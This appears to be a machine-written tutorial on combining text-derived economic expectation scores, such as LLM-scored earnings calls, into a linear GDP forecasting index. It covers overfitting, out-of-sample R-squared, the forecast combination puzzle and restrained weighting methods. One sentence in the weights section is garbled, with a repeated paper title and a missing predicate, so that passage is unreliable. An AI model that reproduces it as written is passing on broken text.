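# Combining text-derived economic expectation scores into one weighted forecasting index: linear methods and overfitting

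## How text becomes a set of scores, and what an index does with them

A text-based forecasting index is a series of numbers that researchers compute from documents, such as news articles or company earnings calls, and use to predict an economic outcome such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP). They usually start by computing several scores from the documents, for example one for firms' revenue expectations, another for hiring and another for the national economy. Each score measures how positive or negative expectations on one subject are in a given month or quarter. A linear index multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights can be equal, or researchers can estimate them by regressing past outcomes on the scores. The regression fits chance patterns in the past data along with lasting ones, a problem called overfitting. An overfitted index can track twenty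 years of history closely and then forecast worse than a plain average of the scores.

Text can be available sooner than official GDP figures and cover more firms than surveys. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, publishes its first estimate about a month after a quarter ends, according to BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*. The estimate sometimes comes later, and BEA's *Release Schedule* listed 23 December as the date for the first figure for the third quarter of 2025. Surveys that ask managers directly about the economy get answers from 200 to 400 firms, according to conference slides by Jha, Qian and colleagues (2025), while thousands of firms discuss their prospects in public every quarter.

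### From documents to scores

Companies voice their economic expectations mostly in earnings calls, where managers present the quarter's results for about twenty minutes and then take analysts' questions for another twenty to forty. *Text as Data in Economic Analysis*, by Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, describes a collection of calls from 12,500 firms in 90 countries, going back to 2002. Its 2019 sample covered a little over half of the US firms in a standard accounting database but 96 percent of US market value. A score built from these calls therefore tilts towards the views of large listed companies.

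The next step is to turn each document into a number. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity*, did this with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo for 149,720 calls held between 2006 and 2023. The model could process only about 3,000 words at a time, so they split each call, typically 7,500 words long, into parts of at most 2,500. They used the same prompt for every part, instructing the model to act as a finance expert, rely only on the text, and judge how the firm expected optimism about the US economy to change over the next quarter. The model had to choose one of five answers and explain its choice in one sentence. The researchers scored "increase substantially" as 1, "increase" as 0.5, "no change" as 0, "decrease" as −0.5 and "decrease substantially" as −1. If a part contained nothing relevant, the model had to say so, and they scored it 0.

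Each call's score is the average of its parts, so a call whose three parts scored 0.5, 0 and 0 has a score of 0.17. The national score for a quarter is the mean over all firms, each counting equally. Over the 72 quarters it averaged −0.013 with a standard deviation of 0.022. That standard deviation is small on a scale with steps of 0.5, since only about one part in 23 has to shift by one step to move the national score by that much. Entering 0 for silence contributes to the small variation, because a call that never mentions the economy counts the same as one whose managers expect no change.

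An airline's report of remarkable demand for its premium seats got the highest score, 1, and a company's report of softer home-furnishing orders got the lowest, −1. Neither passage is mainly about the national economy. When Jha and colleagues sorted the model's explanations for its positive answers by topic, 35 percent concerned financial performance and growth prospects and only 16 percent concerned macroeconomic conditions. An economy score can therefore reflect a good deal of company news, and it will overlap with revenue or demand scores from the same calls.

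The older way to score a text is to count words. Jha and colleagues also did this, using a word list made for finance. They subtracted the number of negative words in a call from the number of positive ones, then divided by the total of both. Counting takes little computing power and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it ignores context. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of "lower inflation", which is usually good news, and "lower growth", which is bad. They had 444 people rate 588 financial news articles and compared the ratings with automatic scores. Scores from FinBERT, a language model tuned to financial text, had a correlation of about 0.75 with the human ratings, and word-list scores about 0.70. The gap looked far wider when they sorted the articles into negative, neutral and positive, partly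 because they counted everything between −0.33 and 0.33 as neutral, and word-list scores rarely fall outside that range.

Classifying articles more accurately does not guarantee a better index. In *Narratives to Numbers*, Hartley (2025) used language models to rebuild a well-known index of economic policy uncertainty that originally counted articles containing certain keywords. The best language model caught 82 percent of the articles that human auditors had marked as relevant, compared with 45 percent for the keyword rule. Yet the familiar negative relation between the index and stock returns disappeared in the rebuilt version. The new classifier admitted different kinds of article, so the index measured something different.

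Summing article scores gives a different measure from averaging them. In *Parsing the pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) started with about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles, kept the 47,000 relevant to growth and the 28,000 relevant to inflation, scored them −1, 0 or 1, and summed the scores. With 60 positive and 40 negative articles, the sum is 20 and the average is 0.2. If the newspaper doubles its coverage in the same tone, the sum rises to 40 but the average stays at 0.2. A summed score therefore combines tone with the amount of coverage, which may well be useful in a crisis, but its weight in the index then applies to both.

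### Weights and the forecast

Once the pipeline exists, another score costs little more than another question. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025)

The model labels each *Wall Street Journal* article "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain" for fourteen macroeconomic quantities, so the same articles yield fourteen series. Jha and colleagues likewise asked fourteen questions about the calls they studied and combined the answers into one index.

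Write $s_{k,t}$ for score number $k$ in period $t$, and $w_k$ for its weight. With $K$ scores, the index is

$$I_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_{k,t}$$

and the forecast comes from

$$y_{t+h} = a + b\,I_t + e_{t+h}.$$

Here $y$ is the target, the outcome to forecast, and $h$ is the horizon, the number of months or quarters ahead. The constant $a$ is the forecast when the index is zero, $b$ converts index points into units of the target, and $e$ is the forecast error. Suppose three scores are 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The index is 0.15 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.17. If $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 4, the forecast is 1.5 + 4 × 0.17 = 2.18 percent growth.

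The simplest index has one score with a weight of 1. Jha and colleagues estimated a $b$ of 0.625 for their national economy score, in a regression that also included interest rates and past GDP growth. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 1.4 percentage points more GDP growth from the quarter before the calls to the quarter after.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that only the products $b\,w_k$ affect the forecast. Doubling every weight and halving $b$ leaves the forecast unchanged, so researchers need a convention, such as requiring the weights to sum to one, to give the weights unique values.

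The substitution also shows how many numbers the regression has to estimate. If the weights are fixed in advance, there are two, $a$ and $b$. If the weights must be estimated too, there are $K + 1$, or fifteen for fourteen scores. An estimation window (the stretch of past data used for the estimates) of 72 quarters then has 36 outcomes per number in the first case and fewer than five in the second.

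A fixed index can fit past outcomes by chance only if the noise in those outcomes happens to line up with it. When a regression estimates the weights instead, every score that happens to line up with the noise gets some weight for it. The fit to the past cannot get worse, because the fixed weights are among the combinations available to the regression, and it will nearly always improve whether or not the extra scores contain anything useful. This comparison assumes that the researcher really did fix the index beforehand, since trying ten sets of weights and keeping the best is another way of estimating them.

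### Measuring fit and forecast error

The usual measure of in-sample fit, the match between a model and the data behind its own estimates, is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences between the outcomes and their mean. For a least-squares regression with a constant, the result lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the variation in the outcomes that the model accounts for.

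An out-of-sample test uses outcomes that played no part in estimating or choosing the model. One measure for it is the root mean squared forecast error: square the errors, average them, take the square root. It comes in the units of the target, and one large miss raises it more than several small ones. The other is the out-of-sample R-squared, which compares the index with a benchmark, the simpler forecast it has to beat:

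$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}^{\,B}_t)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}^{\,B}_t$ is the benchmark's forecast. Take three quarters with growth of 3, 1 and 2 percent, a benchmark that always forecasts the earlier historical mean of 2, and two invented indices.

| Quarter | Outcome | Benchmark | Index A | Index B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
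| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Out-of-sample R-squared | | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Index A halves the benchmark's squared errors, so it scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Index B scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so a forecaster would have done better to use the benchmark. B's forecasts still have a correlation of 0.96 with actual growth, but their swings are too large. Regressing the three outcomes on B's forecasts afterwards would give an in-sample R-squared of 0.92, because the regression would shrink those swings with a slope of 0.46, which forecasters did not have at the time.

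Out-of-sample R-squared is negative when a model's squared error exceeds that of the historical mean, and it has no lower bound. *The out-of-sample R^2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) treats it as a comparison of two forecasting models, both estimated from limited data. Even the historical mean has estimation error. With $n$ independent observations, its expected squared error is $(n+1)/n$ times the variance of the outcome, or 1.4 percent above the variance when $n$ is 72. A model with more to estimate has more estimation error, and its predictors often aren't informative enough to offset the difference. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that only the dividend-price ratio had robust predictive power for stock returns out of sample. All the other predictors from the standard set it examined had a negative out-of-sample R-squared against the historical mean.

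*Forecasting realized volatility in the stock market* (2025) uses the same formula but replaces the mean in the denominator with a rival model's forecasts. A weak rival can make almost any model look good. When Kwon and colleagues forecast the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, a summary of US economic data, 24 months ahead, adding their news index cut the root mean squared error by 78 percent, mostly because the benchmark was weak. That benchmark applied a one-month autoregression (a forecast from the series' own last value) repeatedly, and its error was 5.15, which fell to 1.11 with the news index. When they instead regressed the outcome directly on its value 24 months earlier, the error was 0.84 without the news index and 0.82 with it.

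### Many documents, few outcomes

Language models have made it easier to read more text, but more text won't be enough to determine the weights for national targets. GDP, for example, has only four outcomes a year, however many documents there are. BEA publishes three successive estimates for each quarter, but these are improving measurements of one outcome. According to BEA's *Quick Guide* (2020), its quarterly tables go back to 1947, which makes about 320 quarters to date. A text index can use only the quarters for which text also exists. Hartley applied a language model to some 360 million newspaper articles from 1800 to 1964, and the resulting series overlaps with at most 72 quarters of official quarterly GDP.

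Jha and colleagues also had 72 quarters, with about 2,000 calls in each. More calls would make each quarter's score more precise, but the regression would still have 72 outcomes. Managers' answers about their own firms had a standard deviation of about 0.21. If firms' answers were independent, an average over 2,000 of them would have a sampling error of about 0.005, and doubling the number of calls would reduce that to 0.003. More calls also wouldn't reduce the part of growth that no manager foresaw. The score didn't predict the fall in GDP in the first quarter of 2020, and another 2,000 transcripts from before the pandemic would hardly have changed that.

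Even 72 overstates how much independent information the sample contains. It includes only two recessions, with very different causes, and whatever the weights reflect about downturns comes from those two. Longer horizons leave even less information. For growth up to six quarters ahead, Jha and colleagues had 67 observations, but each spans seven quarters and shares most of them with its neighbours. Only about ten such spans fit into the sample without overlapping.

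Monthly targets ease the shortage of observations somewhat. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) forecasts US unemployment from 130 monthly series running from February 1960 to January 2024, or 768 months. Monthly data gives three times as many observations as quarterly data but covers the same recessions. The shortage can be worse outside the United States. *Improving time series estimation and prediction via transfer learning* (2025) describes twenty quarterly series for Japan, the longest with 276 observations and the shortest with 87. A standard model that needs all twenty series together can use only 87 quarters.

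The count is even smaller when researchers test a language model only on periods after its training data ends, so that the data cannot include the outcomes. For ChatGPT 3.5, Jha and colleagues had 12 such quarters, which they called "insufficient for reliable regression estimation". They turned instead to individual firms, for which they had more than 19,000 observations of sales over the same three years. However, the weights that best predict a company's sales may not be the ones that best predict GDP.

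## Least-squares weights, equal weights and the cost of estimation

Ordinary least squares is the standard way to estimate the weights of an index. It sets the constant and all the weights at once, at the values that make the sum of squared errors over the estimation window as small as possible:

$$\min_{a,\,\beta}\ \sum_t \left(y_{t+h} - a - \beta_1 s_{1,t} - \dots - \beta_K s_{K,t}\right)^2$$

Each $\beta_k$ stands for the product $b\,w_k$, and from here on "weight" means $\beta_k$. To find the solution, subtract the mean from every series, put the scores in a matrix $S$ with one row per quarter and one column per score, and put the outcomes in a column $y$. Then

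$$\hat{\beta} = (S'S)^{-1} S'y$$

$S'y$ measures how each score moved with the outcome, and $S'S$ measures how the scores moved with one another. Multiplying $S'y$ by the inverse of $S'S$ adjusts for the overlap among the scores, so each weight estimates how much the outcome changes when one score moves and the others stay fixed. Scores from the same earnings calls seldom move separately, because a quarter with good revenue news usually has good news about demand and hiring too.

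### Two overlapping scores

With two scores the formula is short enough to work by hand. Standardise the scores and the target, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of the scores with the target, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores:

$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho\, r_2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \hat\beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

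Suppose that over 72 quarters GDP growth has a correlation of $r_1 = 0.40$ with a revenue score and $r_2 = 0.35$ with a hiring score. If the two scores were uncorrelated, their least-squares weights would also be 0.40 and 0.35. If the correlation between the scores, $\rho$, is 0.95, the weights are 0.69 and −0.31. If it is 0.99, they are 2.69 and −2.31. The hiring score gets a negative weight whenever $r_2$ is smaller than $\rho\, r_1$, even though growth tended to be higher when the hiring score was high.

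Suppose the case with a correlation of 0.95 also includes a three-quarter recession, in which the revenue score is 1 standard deviation below its mean, the hiring score is 1.6 below, and growth is 3 below. The old weights forecast growth only 0.2 standard deviations below average, because the negative weight on hiring means that a fall in the hiring score raises the forecast. Re-estimating on all 75 quarters changes the revenue weight from 0.69 to 0.20 and the hiring weight from −0.31 to 0.31, so three observations are enough to make the hiring weight positive and larger than the revenue weight.

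The sum of the weights moved much less, from 0.38 to 0.51. The two scores rise and fall together, so their average varies much more than the gap between them. With a correlation of 0.95, the average has 39 times the variance of half the gap. The regression therefore estimates the sum of the weights fairly precisely, but not how that sum divides between the two scores. The standard error of each weight is 3.2 times what it would be for uncorrelated scores with the same error variance, and at a correlation of 0.99 this ratio rises to 7.1.

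Unstable weights can still produce good forecasts as long as the scores keep moving together, because an error in one weight largely cancels the error in the other. When the scores diverge, the errors stop cancelling and the forecasts get worse. This is likely to happen in a downturn, when people most want the forecast.

### What fourteen useless scores cost

Overlap between the scores makes individual weights hard to interpret, but the number of weights determines the average loss of accuracy from estimating them. The cleanest way to measure that loss is to use scores that contain no information, for example by regressing 72 quarters of growth on a constant and 14 series of random numbers.

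After the mean is subtracted, 72 outcomes can vary in 71 independent directions. If the outcomes are pure noise, their variance is on average spread evenly over those directions, and the regression fits the part that lies in the 14 directions the scores span. The expected in-sample R-squared is therefore 14/71, or about 0.20. The R-squared would exceed 0.30 in about 7 percent of such samples.

The next step is to forecast a new quarter with scores $s_0$. Write $T$ for the number of quarters in the window and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the regression error. The expected squared forecast error is

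$$\sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{T} + (s_0-\bar{s})'(S'S)^{-1}(s_0-\bar{s})\right]$$

The 1 stands for the noise in the new outcome, which no forecaster can avoid, and $1/T$ for the error in the estimated mean. The last term is the error in the weights. If the scores are independent normal draws each quarter, its average is $(1+1/T)\,K/(T-K-2)$, and the whole expression becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)\frac{T-2}{T-K-2}$$

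The expected squared error of the historical mean is $\sigma_y^2(1+1/T)$, where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the outcome. If the scores are useless, $\sigma^2$ equals $\sigma_y^2$, and the ratio of the index's error to the historical mean's is $(T-2)/(T-K-2)$. With 14 scores and 72 quarters, this ratio is 70/56, or 1.25, so the index's squared error is 25 percent larger than the historical mean's and its out-of-sample R-squared is about −0.25.

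Real scores presumably contain something. Let $R^2_*$ be the true R-squared, meaning the one that the best possible weights would reach if nobody had to estimate them. Then $\sigma^2 = (1-R^2_*)\,\sigma_y^2$, and the index beats the historical mean only if

$$(1-R^2_*)\,\frac{T-2}{T-K-2} < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R^2_* > \frac{K}{T-2}$$

With 14 scores and 72 quarters, the break-even value is 14/70, or 0.20. At that value the in-sample R-squared would average about 0.35, so a regression can appear to fit reasonably well and still forecast no better than the mean.

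| Scores | Quarters | In-sample R-squared from noise | Out-of-sample R-squared from noise | True R-squared needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 72 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 72 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 40 | 0.36 | −0.58 | 0.37 |

If a researcher keeps the weights current by re-estimating them on the latest 40 quarters, the 14 scores must explain 37 percent of the variation in growth for the index to forecast as well as the mean. Lowering this break-even value to 5 percent would take 282 quarters of data, or about 70 years.

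These formulas do not depend on the correlation between the scores. Estimating weights for fourteen nearly identical series of noise adds as much forecast error on average as estimating them for fourteen unrelated ones, because the extreme individual weights offset one another. This holds only while new scores have the same correlations as the old ones.

### Serial correlation and breaks

The calculation assumes that the regression errors are independent from quarter to quarter and have constant variance. It also assumes that the scores are jointly normal and independent over time, that the true weights never change, and that the researcher fixed the list of scores in advance. The −0.25 compares expected squared errors, so the result of a test on a dozen quarters could easily be well above or below it.

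Economic scores are usually persistent, and so are the errors of simple growth regressions. Suppose a score and the regression error each follow a first-order autoregression, with coefficients $\phi_s$ and $\phi_e$. In large samples, the variance of an estimated weight then rises by a factor of about $(1+\phi_s\phi_e)/(1-\phi_s\phi_e)$. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.5, the factor is 2.1, so 72 quarters give about as much information as 35 independent ones. With 35 quarters and 14 scores, the break-even rule gives a threshold above 0.4. This figure is rough because the approximation is for one score, but persistence in both the scores and the errors clearly raises the threshold. If the scores are persistent but the errors are not, the factor is 1 and the loss of precision mostly disappears.

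*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) points out that least squares is still unbiased when the errors are serially correlated, but no longer efficient. Generalised least squares makes better use of the same data by modelling this correlation and estimating it together with the weights. It also uses the latest forecast error to help predict the next one.

Breaks in the true weights cause a different problem. Suppose the true weight on a hiring score was 0.6 in the first half of the window and has been 0 since. The regression will estimate a weight near 0.3, which is wrong for every future forecast. More data from the same window would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0. Elliott and Liao (2025) explain in *Combining Forecasts* that the usual remedies are a shorter window or an explicit model of the change, and that both can increase the estimation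 error. The 40-quarter rows of the table show how quickly that error grows.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists faced this trade-off long before they had text scores, when they combined several forecasts of the same outcome. The modern literature starts with "The Combination of Forecasts" by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger (1969). Their example used two statistical forecasts of airline passenger miles for each month of 1953, and Liu and Vasnev reproduce the errors. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while their plain average had a mean squared error of 150.

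Averaging helps because the forecasts disagree. The squared error of an average equals the average of the individual squared errors minus a disagreement term, which for two forecasts is a quarter of their mean squared difference. Here the average's squared error is 192 minus 42. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows that the same kind of decomposition holds for a wide family of accuracy measures, including some for forecasts of whole probability distributions.

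Bates and Granger also derived the weights that minimise the error variance. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the weight on forecast 1 is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}$$

and forecast 2 gets the rest. The monthly airline errors have a covariance of about 108, which gives weights of 0.475 and 0.525. Those weights, chosen with full hindsight, would have lowered the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9. So in the example that started the literature, nearly the whole gain came from combining the forecasts and almost none from weighting them.

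In 1984 Granger and Ramu Ramanathan connected these weights to regression. According to *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, they considered three regressions of the outcome on the forecasts: one with no constant and weights that sum to one, one with no constant and unrestricted weights, and one with a constant and unrestricted weights. The first reproduces the weights of Bates and Granger. Granger and Ramanathan recommended the third, which can correct biased forecasts. This regression has the same form as the one for a text index, with forecasts in place of scores.

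The estimated weights did badly in practice. When James Stock and Mark Watson forecast output growth in seven countries, simple combinations kept beating sophisticated ones, a result they named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Wang and colleagues list many more cases. Least squares did very poorly when the number of forecasts was large, and few schemes beat the simple average when researchers combined professional forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series.

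Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared estimated weights with equal weights using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US forecasters. He took all 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had answered in at least 15 of the same quarters, estimated the weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The equal-weighted average had the smaller error in 64 percent of the groups. Elliott and Liao later repeated the exercise with groups that shared more than 40 quarters, and the average did better in only about half. The groups overlap heavily, so they are far from independent tests, but the difference is what one would expect if short samples are the main problem.

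More recent methods have not improved much on equal weights. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network learns to combine two standard forecasting models directly, without a separate weighting step. The paper reports that this network beat a plain average of the two models' neural versions in about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Four accounts of why averages do so well

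Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the simple average's lead over estimated weights to the error in estimating those weights from a finite sample. In the simplest case, the best weights for two forecasts are equal. Any estimated weight then differs from one half only by chance, and the squared error rises by roughly the average squared gap between the forecast using estimated weights and the simple average. This increase is usually small, but so is the simple average's lead. Smith and Wallis also support a compromise that ignores the covariances between forecast errors and weights each forecast by the inverse of its own mean squared error.

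Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, object to the word "optimal". The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, whereas in practice they are random, because they come from data. If an estimated weight $w$ is independent of two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the variance of the combination contains the extra term

$$\operatorname{var}(w)\,\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2)$$

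If the weight and the forecasts are correlated, the combination can also be biased even though each forecast is unbiased. The supposedly optimal combination is then not guaranteed to beat the average, or even the better of the two forecasts.

They simulated two forecasts with 30 observations to estimate the weight. When the best weight was one half, estimating it raised the error variance by 3 to 4 percent in most settings, but using the weight that ignores the covariance raised it very little. When the forecasts differed a lot in quality, estimation lowered the variance by up to about 15 percent. In one series of settings, equal and estimated weights performed equally well when the estimated weight on the first forecast averaged 0.27, so estimation did not help even when the best split was about one third to two thirds. The bias was negligible throughout, which suggests that the extra variance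 matters much more.

Both accounts concern the loss from estimating the weights. Elliott's also considers the possible gain from optimal weights, which must be small if a small loss is to explain the puzzle. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors has the same sum, a much weaker condition than equal variances and equal correlations. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* calls an equivalent condition the "Golden Criterion" and finds that forecasts of US stock returns come close to meeting it one month ahead. They move away from it at longer horizons, and optimised weights do better again at 12 and 24 months.

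Elliott also examines how much the best weights could improve on equal weights when that condition does not hold. In the survey data, forecasters had similar error variances and their errors were nearly always positively correlated. With equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative weights, the squared error of the average is at most 11 percent larger than that of the best combination for three forecasts, and at most 25 percent larger for four. If the errors of the two most useful forecasters have a correlation of 0.4, the limit for three forecasts falls to less than 5 percent. For most correlation patterns, the difference is much smaller than the maximum.

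Elliott and Liao compared this gain with the loss from estimating the weights, which is about $(m-1)/T$ for $m$ forecasts and $T$ observations. Elliott had noted that this is a best case, because fat-tailed errors or changing weights would increase the loss. Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices for seven forecasts. With 100 observations the loss is 6 percent, and nearly all the possible gains were smaller. With 200 observations it is 3 percent, and 90 percent of the gains were still smaller. One reason the gains are small is that much of every forecaster's error comes from events that none of them could foresee. No weighting removes that shared error, so any improvement is small relative to the total error.

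Forecasters normally estimate each model first and then the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows that when they do, the usual tests of accuracy have little power to tell one set of weights from another. In a simulation where the best weight on one model was 0.25, a test of equal weights against estimated ones detected the difference less than half the time for every sample size below 1,000. A finding of "no significant improvement over the average" is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good. Low power does not explain why averages often have the smaller error outright, which happens because estimating the weights adds error.

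Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models and the weights in a single step, and argue that this makes the puzzle disappear. For a text index in which each model is a regression on one score, estimating everything in one step is the same as regressing the outcome on all the scores. Their result is about large samples, however, and with 14 scores and 72 quarters this joint regression raises the squared error by 25 percent when the scores are noise.

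Liu and Vasnev also suggest correcting the combined forecast instead of searching for better weights. In the airline example, its errors had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. Adding half of last month's error to this month's forecast cuts the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than the original combination achieved. Twelve months of data are weak evidence, but Liu and Vasnev also find a correction of around one half useful in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and it makes estimated weights competitive with the average. The benefit mostly disappears for forecasts four quarters ahead. Part of the poor record of estimated weights therefore seems to come from ignoring serial correlation, at least at short horizons.

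### Averaging scores is not the same as averaging forecasts

The evidence on simple averages comes from averaging forecasts, and scores differ from forecasts in ways that make averaging them riskier. Two forecasts of GDP growth are both in percent, and both are meant to be high when growth will be high. Scores may have different scales. If two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10, the second accounts for 96 percent of the variance of their simple average. The researcher therefore has to standardise the scores before averaging them, using only the means and standard deviations known at the time.

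Each score also needs a sign. More hiring should go with higher growth and more layoffs with lower growth, but the sign for expected inflation or interest rates is less obvious. Suppose 14 uncorrelated scores are equally useful and together have a true R-squared of 0.20. An equal-weight index of them has an R-squared of 0.20 if all the signs are right and 0.07 if three are wrong. A researcher who uses past outcomes to set the signs is estimating again, and the resulting bias is part of the problem of multiple attempts.

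Text-derived scores and professional forecasts differ even more in relevance. Professional forecasters of GDP are at least trying to forecast GDP, and those with poor records tend to drop out of surveys. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue that such screening helps to produce the puzzle, because the forecasts that survive it deserve roughly equal weights. They found that the simple average can get much worse when someone adds a poor or redundant forecast. They also suspect that researchers give less attention to cases where the simple average loses to other methods.

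Nobody has screened a new set of text scores in that way. If only one of 14 uncorrelated scores is relevant, and its true R-squared is 0.20, an equal-weight index of all 14 has a true R-squared of 0.20/14, or 0.014. With one slope estimated over 72 quarters, that index only just matches the historical mean. The full regression also breaks even at a true R-squared of 0.20, so neither method improves on the historical mean, although the relevant score would have done so alone.

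Redundant scores also distort an average. If ten of the 14 scores are about company finances, an equal-weight index mostly measures company finances. Elliott and Liao find that averaging does worst in a similar situation, where a block of nearly identical forecasts outweighs a few independent ones. In one of their simulations with eight forecasts and 100 observations, when the best combination was the average of just two forecasts, the squared error was 1.74 for the average of all eight and 1.61 for estimated weights. When the best combination was the average of seven, the full average did better, with an error of 1.16 compared with 1.23 for estimated weights.

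Another option is to turn each score into a forecast before averaging. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* does this with its financial predictors, regressing the outcome on each one separately and averaging the resulting forecasts. The separate regressions account for differences in units and signs. They also keep the error added by noise very low. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, averaging the forecasts from 14 uncorrelated useless scores raises the squared error by only about 0.1 percent over the historical mean, compared with 25 percent for the joint regression. If the scores are nearly identical, the increase is still only 1.4 percent.

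Averaging the forecasts is safer, but it loses accuracy when the scores contain separate pieces of information. Each forecast reflects one piece, and averaging 14 forecasts divides each one's contribution by 14. If the scores are uncorrelated and jointly have a true R-squared of 0.20, the average forecast has an R-squared of only about 0.03, because it barely moves from the mean. An equal-weight index with the right signs avoids this problem because its single slope can scale the whole index up.

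### When estimated weights should win

The noise calculation also gives a direct comparison between estimated weights and an equal-weight index. Let $R^2_E$ be the true R-squared of the equal-weight index, which still needs one slope. Estimated weights have the smaller expected squared error if

$$\frac{1-R^2_*}{1-R^2_E} < \frac{T-K-2}{T-3}$$

Estimating the weights is worthwhile only if the best weights remove more than a share $(K-1)/(T-3)$ of the error variance that equal weights leave. For 14 scores and 72 quarters the share is 13/69, or 19 percent, close to the 18 percent that Elliott and Liao's $(m-1)/T$ gives. If an equal-weight index explains 10 percent of the variation in growth, the best weights must explain more than 27 percent. With 40 quarters they must explain more than 42 percent.

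Estimated weights are therefore most likely to beat equal weights when the scores differ greatly in usefulness, when some duplicate others, or when the researcher has no good basis for choosing their signs. The relation between the scores and the outcome must also stay stable, and there must be enough independent outcomes for the number of weights. With 768 independent months, as many as in the longest US unemployment sample mentioned earlier, the hurdle for 14 scores would be only 1.7 percent. But actual months are far from independent, and text rarely covers such a long period.

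With quarterly data, shortening the list of scores helps more than slightly lengthening the sample. With three scores chosen in advance, the hurdle is 2/69, or about 3 percent, and the scores could quite plausibly differ in usefulness by that much. Penalties and factor methods are meant to achieve a similar reduction in estimation error without dropping most of the scores.

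## Restraining the weights with factors, penalties and constraints

Least squares gives each score whatever weight fits the past best. A forecaster can restrain these weights by first merging the scores into a few series, by adding a penalty for large weights, or by ruling out some weights. The restrained weights are usually biased, meaning wrong on average, but they change less from one sample to the next.

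The table compares the methods using three scores. Two are the revenue and hiring scores from before, which over 72 quarters have correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 with GDP growth and 0.95 with each other. The third is a credit score, which measures how easily firms expect to borrow and has a correlation of 0.30 with growth and none with the other two scores. All series have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives each method's forecast for a recession quarter in which revenue is 1 standard deviation below its mean, hiring is 1.6 below and credit is average.

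| Method | Revenue | Hiring | Credit | Recession forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Equal weights, one slope | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.56 |
| First principal component | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Partial least squares, one component | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.56 |
| Ridge | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.37 |
| Lasso | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Elastic net | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.33 |
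| Non-negative least squares | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Ridge towards equal weights | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.48 |

In the earlier example, growth fell 3 standard deviations below average in such a quarter, so all of these forecasts are much too high. But every restrained method forecasts a larger fall than least squares does, because none of them keeps the negative weight on hiring.

### Principal components and partial least squares

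Principal components analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. With the scores in the matrix $S$, it finds the weights $v$ that solve

$$\max_{v}\ \tfrac{1}{T}\,v'S'S\,v \quad\text{subject to}\quad v'v = 1$$

The result is the first component. The second is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The researcher then regresses the target on the first few components, often called factors. Because $v$ is chosen without using the outcomes, it cannot fit the noise in them. With 14 useless scores and 72 quarters, a regression on one component raises the expected squared error by about 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for the regression on all 14.

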